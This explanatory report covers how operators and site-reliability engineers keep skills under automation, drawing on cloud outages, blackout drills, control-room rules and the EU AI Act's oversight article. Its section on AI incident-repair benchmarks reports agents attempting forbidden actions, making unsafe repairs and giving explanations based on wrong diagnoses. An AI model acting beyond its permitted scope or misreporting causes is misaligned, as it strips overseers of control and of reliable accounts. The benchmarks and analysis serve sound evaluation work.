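Research on displays should transfer more easily, because grid and pipeline operators also see their systems through a few screens. On a pipeline such as Enbridge's, an ecological display could show how much oil has entered and left the line since a restart.

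A company could also check its computer logs to see which pages operators opened in the first ten minutes of past disturbances. If they repeatedly failed to open a page with an important reading, that reading should be on a display that is always visible.

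## Automated networks and the engineers who repair them

A cloud company can change its software many times a day, while a nuclear control room may keep the same design for decades. The people who keep a cloud service running are often called site-reliability engineers, a job Google created in the early 2000s. They write software that installs new versions of a program, adds servers when traffic rises and restarts whatever has crashed. When that software can't fix a problem, an alert goes to the engineer on call, who may be asleep at home.

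### How the work differs from a control room

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) describes how the on-call engineer has to decide whether there is a real incident, which symptoms belong together and what changed, while alerts keep coming, many of them redundant. The engineer isn't expected to watch a quiet screen for hours, so the vigilance decrement matters less than it does for grid operators. But the engineer starts without knowing what the system is doing.

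Automatic repairs may have changed the system by the time an engineer steps in. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software developers, Reed points out that the engineer has to work out both what went wrong and what the automation has already tried. For example, software that responds to slow web pages by adding servers may overload the database behind them.

Many failures start with a change the company made itself. Tian and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a large cloud service, in which faulty code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. Pipeline control rooms have such failures too, as the database edit at Bellingham showed, but pipeline companies also have to deal with corrosion and damage from excavators.

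Site-reliability engineers can also alter the system they supervise, by changing a program's settings, correcting its code or returning to the previous version, which is called rolling back. A grid operator can't rewrite the generation-control program during a blackout, and physical damage such as a burst pipe can't be rolled back. A rollback often works even if nobody yet knows why the new version failed. This weakens Bainbridge's argument, because an engineer who is out of practice at diagnosis may still be able to restore the service. However, a rollback is only possible if the engineer can reach the system, and it may not undo damage the fault has already caused elsewhere.

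### Meta, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its sister services disappeared from the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, according to the summary of Richard's (2022) conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Facebook, now Meta, published its own account the next day (Facebook, 2021).

The trouble began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead shut down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

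A second automatic system then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. If one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but when the whole backbone went down, the servers all stopped announcing their locations, and nobody outside could find them even though they were still working.

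Facebook's engineers couldn't log in remotely, because their usual access depended on the failed network and the separate backup route was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to modify. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* adds that the card-key system had stopped working, which Facebook's account doesn't mention.

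The engineers had to be on site to confirm the cause and restore the backbone. They then brought services back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. They had practised this in planned failure exercises, although none had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

The engineers therefore mainly lacked access, without which they couldn't get the information they needed to diagnose the problem, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 could still send commands but didn't know that anything was wrong. Facebook's account doesn't suggest that its engineers had lost skill, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer this. Facebook also declined to give Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, more detail about the audit tool, so outsiders can't judge whether someone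 should have found the bug earlier.

Facebook accepted slower recovery to get better everyday security. That tradeoff may be right for a social network, but a grid company would have to weigh the security against hours without electricity.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, began without a human command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

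One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that one can fail without stopping the updates. On the night of 19 October, they conflicted:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
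2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and the address record for the whole region became empty.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. AWS had designed the Enactor with as few dependencies as possible so that it could help with recovery in any situation, but people had to repair this fault by hand.

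| Time (Pacific), 19–20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Programs can no longer find DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the address records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records; the system that manages AWS's rented servers becomes overloaded |
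| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting parts of that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start some new servers, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects faulty health checks on the equipment that distributes traffic |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic response to those checks |
| 1:50 p.m. | New servers start normally again |
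| 2:20 p.m. | AWS considers the outage over |

Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but after-effects extended the outage to 14 and a half hours. Each physical server needs a temporary registration, called a lease, before it can accept new customers. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all. The work took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, so the system was fully occupied but made no progress.

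AWS writes that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this failure. Its engineers had access by then, but they tried several remedies before finding that limiting new work and restarting selected machines cleared the queue. Skill decay is a poor explanation for their difficulty, because they could not have lost practice at a recovery the company had never worked out.

The faulty health checks came from another automatic system. New servers went into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed their checks and the software removed working equipment. AWS restored the lost capacity by switching off the automatic removals. Many control-room operators could not switch off a malfunctioning protection system so freely. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

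### Repair tools that fail with the system

Like Facebook and AWS, the monitoring company Datadog found that its engineers' tools depended on the systems being repaired. Its *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) describes how the company lost 60% of its computing capacity. In its European region, a system patch had disconnected servers from the network, and restarting them would have fixed the problem. The engineers took some time to realise this because they had lost both their monitoring and access to the software that manages the servers.

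A company can look for such dependencies before an emergency by listing what an engineer would need, including passwords, chat, door locks and instructions, and checking which of these work with the main network off. It should check backups the same way, since Facebook lost both its main access route and its backup. If the company that ran the Bellingham pipeline had made such a list, it would have found that its operators could start an unstaffed pump only through SCADA.

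### AI agents that repair incidents

Companies are now testing agents built on language models for this work. These agents read alerts and logs, run commands to narrow down the cause, then change a setting or rewrite code. In three benchmarks published in 2026, researchers deliberately introduced faults into running copies of software systems and measured how well agents handled them.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
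|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* (May) | Diagnose and fix a failure | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% fixed |
| *SRE-Marathon* (September) | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| *Incident-Arena* (October) | Repair one incident within an hour, using limited permissions | 64.3% passed |

The scores aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks define success differently. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks in 3,000 trials. A repair passed only if the service kept working under new traffic and the fix survived a restart or a second occurrence of the trigger. The agent also had to leave protected data alone and stay within its permitted scope. The researchers chose tasks to expose weaknesses in leading models, so the best agent might do better on a company's ordinary incidents. With only 20 tasks, a different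 selection could also change the result noticeably.

*SRE-Marathon* is closer to a bad night on call. The agent ran every two minutes and had to work out for itself which alerts belonged together, with about six faults active at once on average. The score for a run is:

100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc)/3

For each fault, a is 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, b is 1 if it found the cause, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempted a forbidden action at any point, d is 1 and the score is halved. An agent that found every cause but repaired nothing would get 67 points, so a score of 41.3 is little evidence of successful repairs. Tian and colleagues report that agents almost never completed a repair in time.

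The time limit was severe, though. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it, whereas AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to locate one cause. Tian and colleagues didn't test any engineers, so nobody knows how one would have scored. They also used only two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and stronger models might do better.

In DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs that Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. The test covers one kind of system, but it suggests that a high repair rate can include many unsafe repairs if a benchmark doesn't check for them.

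An agent can also fix a problem without understanding it. In *SREGym* (2026), agents fixed the problem in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% after a wrong one, partly because they kept observing the system and adjusting it. When a fix follows a wrong diagnosis, the service recovers, but an engineer who reads the agent's explanation may learn the wrong cause.

If a company let an AI agent try to fix incidents first, its engineers would be left with the ones the agent couldn't solve, as Bainbridge warned, and might find that the agent had already altered the system. They should be able to reverse some of those changes if the agent kept a reliable record of them.

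### Do engineers lose their troubleshooting skill?

The evidence people usually cite in this debate does not compare engineers' unaided skill before and after a period of using AI. Reed mentions an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. It tested speed with early-2025 tools, not what the developers could do alone afterwards. The result is still a reason to distrust engineers' own impressions of how AI affects them.

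Reed also describes an experiment in which nurses performed 53–67% better with AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These effects show reliance on advice during a task, which could disappear once the advice stops. Nurses who saw only an explanation from the AI coped better with its errors than those who saw only its recommendation. An incident tool could likewise present the relevant logs without naming a cause.

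Practitioners' reports are more direct but less reliable. In March, Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, spoke about AI in incidents at SREcon, a conference for site-reliability engineers. *The Ironies of AI²* (Reed, 2026) briefly summarizes the talk. In the version he gave at QCon San Francisco, he retold cases other engineers had shared. In one, a team used AI to translate part of a program into Go, a programming language few of them knew. The new code had no tests, the team struggled to review it, and it caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the outage two to three times longer, but says he can't prove it.

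The team in that case had never known Go, since the person who wrote the original service had left long before. AI let them attempt the repair without finding someone who knew the language. Reed therefore asks engineers to tell the incident coordinator when they use AI, so the coordinator can bring in an expert sooner.

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen expects experts who only supervise agents to become beginners again. He offers no data and writes that the loss of skill is not yet visible, because most people have used agents for only a few months and still do much of the work themselves. His prediction follows from Bainbridge's argument, so it can't count as evidence for that argument.

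Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest claim, arguing in a position paper that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities oversight requires. They ran no experiment, and their evidence for a lasting loss comes mainly from other fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result a Norwegian trial did not reproduce. They also cite lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may partly reflect less effort. Their sources on fatigue among users of coding agents include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

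The paper has better support for its claim that agents are hard to supervise. It cites a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *SRE-Marathon* shows that the second assumption is risky. Tian and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty changes that passed the programs' own tests but still broke the service, so a developer who relied on those tests would have approved all of them.

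Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan already under way. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't establish whether engineers get worse at troubleshooting. A company could test that by having engineers diagnose past incidents without the agent, repeating the test a year later, and comparing their results with those of a group that had not used agents.

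### More time to learn the system

Automation may also improve engineers' knowledge. An engineer who restarts the same crashed program every night learns little from the fiftieth restart, and could spend that time finding out why it crashes. Writing the automation can teach even more, because the engineer has to think through how the program might fail. Reed himself suggests that AI could provide efficiency while people use the time saved to be more thorough.

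This depends on how the company uses the time it saves. The accountants at AccComp also had software that saved them work, and they stopped learning. A cloud company might use the saved hours to release more features, and engineers who ask an agent to write the automation may skip the thinking that made writing it educational. When someone in Reed's audience asked how to keep people learning a skill they had handed over to AI, he offered no specific remedy and said experienced engineers would have to argue for better incentives.

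Engineers could spend the extra time on incident reviews, in which they reconstruct what happened during an outage and what each person knew. Some now want AI to write the report. Reed objects that a summary covers only what is already in the record, while a review should uncover what nobody wrote down. He recalls an incident that happened because someone had come back from holiday.

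## Simulator practice and restoration drills

Facebook's engineers restored their services in stages in 2021, as they had practised in planned failure exercises. Such practice can replace some of the experience that automation takes away. Companies can also give operators regular turns at manual control, or train them with part-task trainers (devices for practising one piece of the job), full simulators and live drills.

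| Method | Skill it maintains best | Main cost | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual control | Judging amount and timing; a current picture of the process | The automation's savings during those hours | Mistakes affect the real process |
| Part-task trainer | One skill, such as recognising a fault on a display | Low | Operators may overrate their readiness for the whole job |
| Full simulator | Diagnosis, procedures and teamwork under time pressure | Building it, updating it and freeing staff to use it | Operators learn behaviour that the real system does not have |
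| Live drill | Working with field crews on real equipment | Extra staff and planning | Damaged equipment or customers without power |
| Planned failure exercise | Recovery without the usual tools and experts | Many people's time | Accidental outages |

A more realistic simulator is not always worth the money. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, if the readings settle into a distinctive pattern and the operator has time to wait for it. A small pipeline leak may show only as a slow fall in pressure, so operators need to practise spotting it on a simulator in which readings change over time.

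Regular manual control is the only one of these methods in which operators work with the process in its current state, but companies will naturally schedule it for calm hours. Operators then get little practice in the conditions where they are most likely to have to take over.

### Restarting a grid after a blackout

Restarting a grid after a blackout is the clearest case of a rare, manual, high-stakes task. An operator may never have to do it in their career, much of the software for normal operation is of little use on a blacked-out grid, and any delay keeps people without power for longer. Operators have never been able to learn this task from routine work, so grid companies have long relied on drills.

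Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps and fans before they can generate any. A restart therefore goes roughly like this:

1. Operators start a power station that needs no outside supply, often a hydroelectric plant or a small gas turbine.
2. They energise a line from it to a larger power station.
3. The larger station uses this supply to start its pumps and fans, and then its generators.
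4. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, which gives the generators enough demand to run steadily and helps control the voltage.
5. They join the resulting islands of working grid once the islands' voltages, frequencies and the timing of their alternating current match.

Each step in restoring power after a blackout can undo the earlier ones. A line with no load pushes the voltage up. A transformer can stay magnetised and briefly draw several times its full normal current when operators reconnect it. At first, one generator also has to hold the frequency and voltage alone, which many generators normally do together.

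This is why the blocks have to be small. When operators add demand, the frequency initially falls at this rate:

fall in hertz per second = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the added demand and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. On a European island with 100 MW of generators and an H of 4 seconds, adding a 5 MW block would make the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz per second until the generators responded, while a 20 MW block would make it fall by 1.25 hertz per second. On a 10,000 MW grid, the same 20 MW block would barely change the frequency. Operators also can't be sure how much demand a block will add, because after a long outage all the fridges and heaters come on together.

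After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30, about three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some first attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, more than 15 hours after the blackout began. In South Australia in 2016, a self-starting unit failed to energise the next power station.

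### What a restoration drill rehearses and omits

FERC, the US federal energy regulator, examined restoration plans at nine grid companies in a study that began in 2017. All nine held periodic drills, and most used a training simulator with the same SCADA and energy management tools that operators use every day. Operators practised the switching sequence, and some trainers added surprises, such as an unavailable self-starting unit. One company based its scenarios on the outages on its grid on the day of the drill.

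A restart can succeed in simulation but fail on the real system. Most of the companies' engineers left large transformers, other than the one at the self-starting unit, out of the detailed simulations they used to check their plans. Some estimated the demand of the next station's motors with a formula instead of measuring it. One company discovered in a live test that its 13-kilovolt generator could not energise a large transformer on the planned route. It succeeded in later tests by lowering the generator's voltage to about 4 kilovolts, which limited the surge of current, and then revised its procedures and training.

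Drills can also fail to simulate the loss of operators' tools. FERC (2017) studied which restoration steps become difficult without SCADA or an energy management system, and where companies could build these conditions into training. A drill with working screens gives operators no practice in restarting the grid by telephoning substations. An afternoon exercise also leaves out the handover of a partly restored grid to the next shift after twelve hours, when the outgoing operators are tired.

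Live tests reveal more, but they require extra control-room staff, and crews with radios at substations and along the lines. Some customers may have to lose power. Owners of the second power station sometimes refuse to take part because they fear damage, and emissions rules left one company about two hours for its annual test of its gas units. Every company that had run these longer tests considered them valuable. But FERC had sought volunteers with testing experience, and it did not measure whether operators performed better afterwards.

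### Google's failure exercises

Google's site-reliability engineers started the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. For several days each year, the company deliberately breaks some of its systems and bars key experts and managers from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, gives an insider's account of the results.

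In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a real data centre there and disconnecting the headquarters. Disconnecting the headquarters cut off services that some teams had moved from the data centre to their own workstations. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of those workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency calls, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that the exercise had disabled. Facebook's engineers faced similar dependencies during a real outage in 2021.

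Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre, where staff had to buy diesel without the usual approvers. They did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. During the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people tried to join, but the call could hold only 40.

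That improvement shows that staff learned where to find a plan, which is much easier than diagnosing a fault. To practice wider skills, many Google teams already used a format borrowed from role-playing games. In a typical game, one engineer describes an outage, a colleague says what they would check, and the first engineer reveals what that check would show. This costs little and can't break anything, but it only covers outages that the person leading the game can imagine.

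DiRT takes up hundreds of people's time and has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Google prepares a way to reverse each test and exempts services it already knows would fail. A grid company can't reverse a blackout so easily, but it could copy the ban on experts by sending its most experienced operator home before a drill. Even Google's exercises missed things, and Krishnan, of the DiRT programme, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

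### How often people need to practise

The best evidence on practice intervals comes from medicine. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals and tested them after a year.

| Practice interval | Finished the study | Performed excellently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 21% |
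| 12 months | 48 | 15% |

Monthly practice worked much better, but fewer people completed it, and those who did may have been more committed. Resuscitation is also largely a physical skill, so operators might need more or less frequent practice to maintain their diagnostic skills. No comparable trial with grid or pipeline operators is known. For the Iberian grid, Digital Substation reports a call for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage control or protection. That interval may suit equipment, but an operator could forget a great deal in three years.

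Simulator training can carry over to real emergencies. Wayne and colleagues (2008) compared hospital doctors who led the response to real cardiac arrests. Second-year trainees who had practised on a patient simulator took 68% of the actions that guidelines required, compared with 44% for third-year trainees who had not. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, but the simulator group did better despite having a year less experience. A 2011 review cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Nobody can test restoration drills in the same way, because national blackouts are rarer than cardiac arrests and resemble one another less.

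Companies also need to record how much practice people get. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was ill-equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

### Unknown faults and retrained controllers

Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and spending more money doesn't remove that limit. Trainers can, however, simulate rare faults unfamiliar to the trainee and teach strategies that apply to many faults. A grid operator might learn to pause any switching that isn't urgent, compare two independent measurements, and ask what else could produce the same readings.

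There is some evidence that learning general diagnostic rules helps people diagnose unfamiliar faults. In 1977 Andrew Shepherd and colleagues taught people to diagnose faults from the control panel of a simulated plant. On faults they had not seen before, those who had learned the rules did better than those who had learned the theory of the plant. The researchers had designed these faults, however, so the study did not test faults that nobody had foreseen.

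With a learned controller, the simulator has to reproduce the controller as well as the grid. A company can run an exact copy of the controller's software, but the copy gets its inputs from a model of the grid. Near the edge of the controller's operating envelope, a small error in that model might cause the copy to take an action that the real controller would not.

Retraining the controller can also make what operators learned in the simulator out of date. Suppose they learn that the controller orders extra reserve whenever wind forecasts disagree, and then engineers retrain it and it stops doing this. The company could replay recorded situations through the old and new versions, and call operators in for practice when an important response has changed. It should also teach what stays the same between versions, such as how to disconnect the controller.

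Practice in an inaccurate simulator can be worse than none. In November 2001, an Airbus A300 crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the pilot's rudder movements tore off its tail fin. US investigators found that an airline simulator exercise could have taught the pilot to overestimate the effect of another aircraft's wake and to respond in a way that worked differently in the real aircraft.

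### How much work people should keep

The September 2026 paper by Gan and Gan offers a method for deciding how much human checking skill a company needs. It sets no fixed share of work for people, and finds no general reason to make that share as large as possible. The company first names an error that its staff must be able to catch without the automatic checker, and chooses how often they must catch it. It then keeps enough extra skill to last until retrained staff or outside help can contribute:

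skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that remains each month, and L is the number of months before new training helps. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and training takes four months to help, they need about 1.37 times the required skill when the checker fails.

Gan and Gan measure skill as the square of d′, the sensitivity index from vigilance research, minus the level of a person without the relevant training. In their example, staff must catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. With the same monthly loss and four-month delay, they would have to catch about 96% at the start to still catch 90% in the fourth month.

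Their economic model shows what companies would choose if they only minimised the combined cost of errors, practice and training:

| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught when it fails | After ten periods of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The percentages in the second column are therefore predictions from invented numbers, not advice. A company could instead require its staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time. With the best checker, this requirement raises the total cost in the model by about 15%, but the total is still about a third lower than with the middle checker. In the model, a company can therefore maintain a substantial reserve of skill and keep most of the benefit of better automation.

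The method assumes that the company knows when the checker has failed, that skill fades at a steady rate, and that people's skill adds useful information even while the checker works. It also leaves out situation awareness. Even a perfectly practised control room operator may need 15 minutes to understand what is happening. Skill loss is also hard to measure, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the loss from one period without practice. A small control room would have to combine results from several operators or repeated tests.

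Staff can also meet the requirement without becoming more skilled. In the illustration, staff with the best checker could immediately raise their detection from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. A grid company could do something similar by postponing any switching plan that looks doubtful until the checker is back.

### What manual practice costs

Practice in manual mode gives up some of the efficiency gained from automation. Swissgrid's projected saving of €58 million a year allows a rough estimate of the loss. If 20 operators each ordered reserves by hand for two hours a month, the system would be in manual mode for 480 hours a year, or 5.5% of the time. This would cost about €3.2 million, assuming the saving is spread evenly over the year. If operators actually had to replace the Autopilot once every five years, the practice would have to save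 €16 million each time to pay for itself. This seems unlikely with automatic reserve as a backup.

Swissgrid could get much of the benefit of manual control, using only staff time, by having operators write down a forecast and an order before they see the Autopilot's. The operators would not find out how the market would have responded to their order, so an occasional hour of real manual control would still be useful.

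The cost objection is weaker for a controller whose failure could black out a region, because €3.2 million a year is small compared with the damage. But operators practising on the real grid could cause that damage themselves. Live manual control is therefore easiest to allow where mistakes do little damage, which is also where a company needs it least. For dangerous tasks, operators have to do most of their practice on a simulator, and the company has to check the simulator against live tests of the equipment.

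## Rules on training, fatigue and alarms

Regulators set minimum standards for many control rooms, so a company may have to provide some manual practice even if it thinks the practice costs too much. Pipeline companies in the United States follow federal regulations, and grid companies there and in much of Canada follow NERC's reliability standards. US nuclear companies follow stricter rules from the NRC. Almost all of these rules were written before control rooms used learned controllers.

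The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), published its control-room rules in *Pipeline Safety* (2009), after the fire at Bellingham and other accidents. One section covers gas (49 CFR 192.631) and another covers oil and other hazardous liquids (49 CFR 195.446). PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* lists the same ten paragraphs for both. Unlike in this report, "operator" in these rules means the pipeline company and "controller" means the person at the desk.

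### Training and practice

eCFR's *Control room management*, the current federal rule for liquid pipelines, requires companies to train operators to recognise abnormal conditions and to respond to several that occur together or in sequence. Companies must also teach operators how the pipeline behaves and let them review the procedure before they use a rare set-up. They may use a tabletop exercise instead of a simulator.

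Companies have to review their training programmes every year, but the rule doesn't set how often each operator must practise. A separate federal rule requires companies to re-evaluate their staff's qualifications at intervals the companies choose.

During the Marshall pipeline spill, shift leads and an analyst told the operator to keep pumping. The NTSB then recommended team training, and PHMSA added it to its rules in 2017. Companies must now run joint exercises for operators and the people they work with, and define who may overrule an operator and what qualifications that requires.

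NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003) requires certified operators at every desk that controls the high-voltage grid in real time. Candidates must show competence in subjects such as voltage, protection and emergency operations, but supervising an automatic system is not a separate subject. A certified operator must directly supervise any uncertified colleague who controls the grid, but the standard does not require this for software that does the same work.

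NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005) adds a requirement for continuing training. A company must list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on, train its operators in them and verify that each operator can do them. If it adds or changes a task, it must verify its operators' abilities again within six months. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the current version, which also covers support staff. Another standard, PER-006, covers people who control generators at power stations. According to Dahlgren, a reliability specialist at the plant-services company NAES, it replaced a vague duty to be familiar with protection systems.

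The task list in PER-005 should work well for new tasks that a controller creates for operators, such as checking its forecasts, but it may work badly for the task the controller takes over. If operators no longer order reserves themselves, a company could remove that task from the list and would then no longer have to verify that operators can do it.

NERC does require practice for restarting the grid after a blackout. Under *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005), each grid company needs a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees several grid companies. MISO had this role in 2003. *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires coordinators to train their own operators in restoration every year and to hold two drills a year. Coordinators have to invite each grid company in their plan to a drill at least once every two years, so a company's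 operator who misses one could go about four years without a joint drill.

Nuclear operators face much closer checks. They requalify at least every two years, with a written examination and a yearly operating test. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

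The NRC's regulations also list manoeuvres that operators have to perform, some of them every year. One is controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand during start-up and shutdown, which operators can do on a simulator. This is the closest these US rules come to requiring practice without automation. However, the NRC can instead approve a training programme based on a company's own analysis of the job, so some operators may not work through the list.

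A 2017 European Union regulation on grid operation requires grid companies to train and certify their real-time operators. The training takes place on the job and in a simulated grid, and covers exceptional situations. A certificate lasts at most five years.

### Working hours

| Control room | Limit on working hours |
|---|---|
| US pipelines | The company sets its own maximum; schedules must allow eight hours of continuous sleep |
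| North American grid | Apparently none in NERC's standards |
| US nuclear power | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days |

Nuclear operators must also normally have at least ten hours off between shifts. The NRC adopted these limits in 2008 and allows exceptions when safety requires them.

Pipeline companies can likewise exceed their own maximum hours in an emergency. They have to train operators and supervisors to recognise fatigue, but this helps only if a tired operator can go home. PER-003 specifies who may work at a grid desk but doesn't limit their hours, though employment law or company policy may.

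None of these rules limits how long an operator can watch the same displays without a break. A company could comply with the nuclear limits and still have an operator watch a quiet process for two hours at a time, long enough for the vigilance decrement Mackworth measured to set in.

### How many alarms are too many?

Two voluntary industry standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the closely related international IEC 62682, give companies more specific guidance on alarms. They define an alarm as a visible or audible signal of an equipment fault, a process deviation or an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. By this definition, a message that requires no response is not an alarm, so the pressure alarm that sounds whenever a neighbouring pump starts shouldn't be one.

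An alarm's priority depends on how serious the consequences would be and how little time the operator has to respond. With three levels, the usual target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half of all alarms are high priority, the label doesn't help an operator decide what to deal with first.

The standards also suggest average rates for one operator:

| Period | Probably acceptable | Highest manageable |
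|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 12 |
| 1 day | About 150 | About 300 |

More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and floods should occur less than 1% of the time. These numbers are guidance, based more on industry experience than on controlled experiments. Before the company in the Gramercy accident cut back its leak alarms, those alarms alone would have reached the acceptable daily total for one operator.

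A low alarm rate doesn't show that an alarm system works. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms while their software was stalled. Since 2018, NERC's standard on real-time monitoring, TOP-010, has required grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when alarm processing fails, which directly addresses one of the main problems at FirstEnergy. At Marshall, the alarms worked and were few enough to read, so neither a target alarm rate nor a monitor would have changed the outcome.

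The pipeline rules require a written alarm plan but set no target alarm rate. Each month, the company must identify safety-related points that have given false alarms or had their alarms switched off by staff. At least once a year, with no gap longer than 15 months, it must also check the alarm limits and whether each operator has enough time to analyse alarms and react.

A learned alarm filter would complicate these checks. It could bring the rate down to six an hour by hiding the rest, even if one of the hidden alarms was important. The rule requires companies to look for "inhibited" alarms, but it isn't clear whether that includes an alarm the filter hid once and displayed the next day. A company could avoid the problem by recording and reviewing every alarm the filter hides.

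### Shift changes and loss of automation

Pipeline companies must record shift changes and specify what information the outgoing operator passes on. Enbridge's procedures did not require a written record at the time of the Marshall spill.

At least once a year, companies also have to test their backup SCADA systems and verify a communication plan for running the pipeline manually. At Bellingham, the operator had to telephone an electrician to get a pump shut down. Under today's rule, a company should already know whom to call and whether the call will get through, but a communication test can't show whether the operator would give the right instructions.

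Companies must coordinate with control-room staff on changes that could affect the control room. Retraining a neural-network controller seems to fall under this duty. The more specific duty to involve control-room representatives in planning concerns physical changes to equipment or configuration, so a company could argue that new network weights don't count. Operators might then not know that the controller's behaviour had changed.

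None of the pipeline or grid rules described here sets how much warning an automatic controller must give before an operator takes over.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with handover more directly. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines are not on that list. The article's requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

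The provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (the article uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state

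The company that uses the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because people can know about it and still skip checks. Bahner and colleagues got people to check more by letting them see the automatic aid fail during training. A company could do the same, but the article doesn't specify how people should learn.

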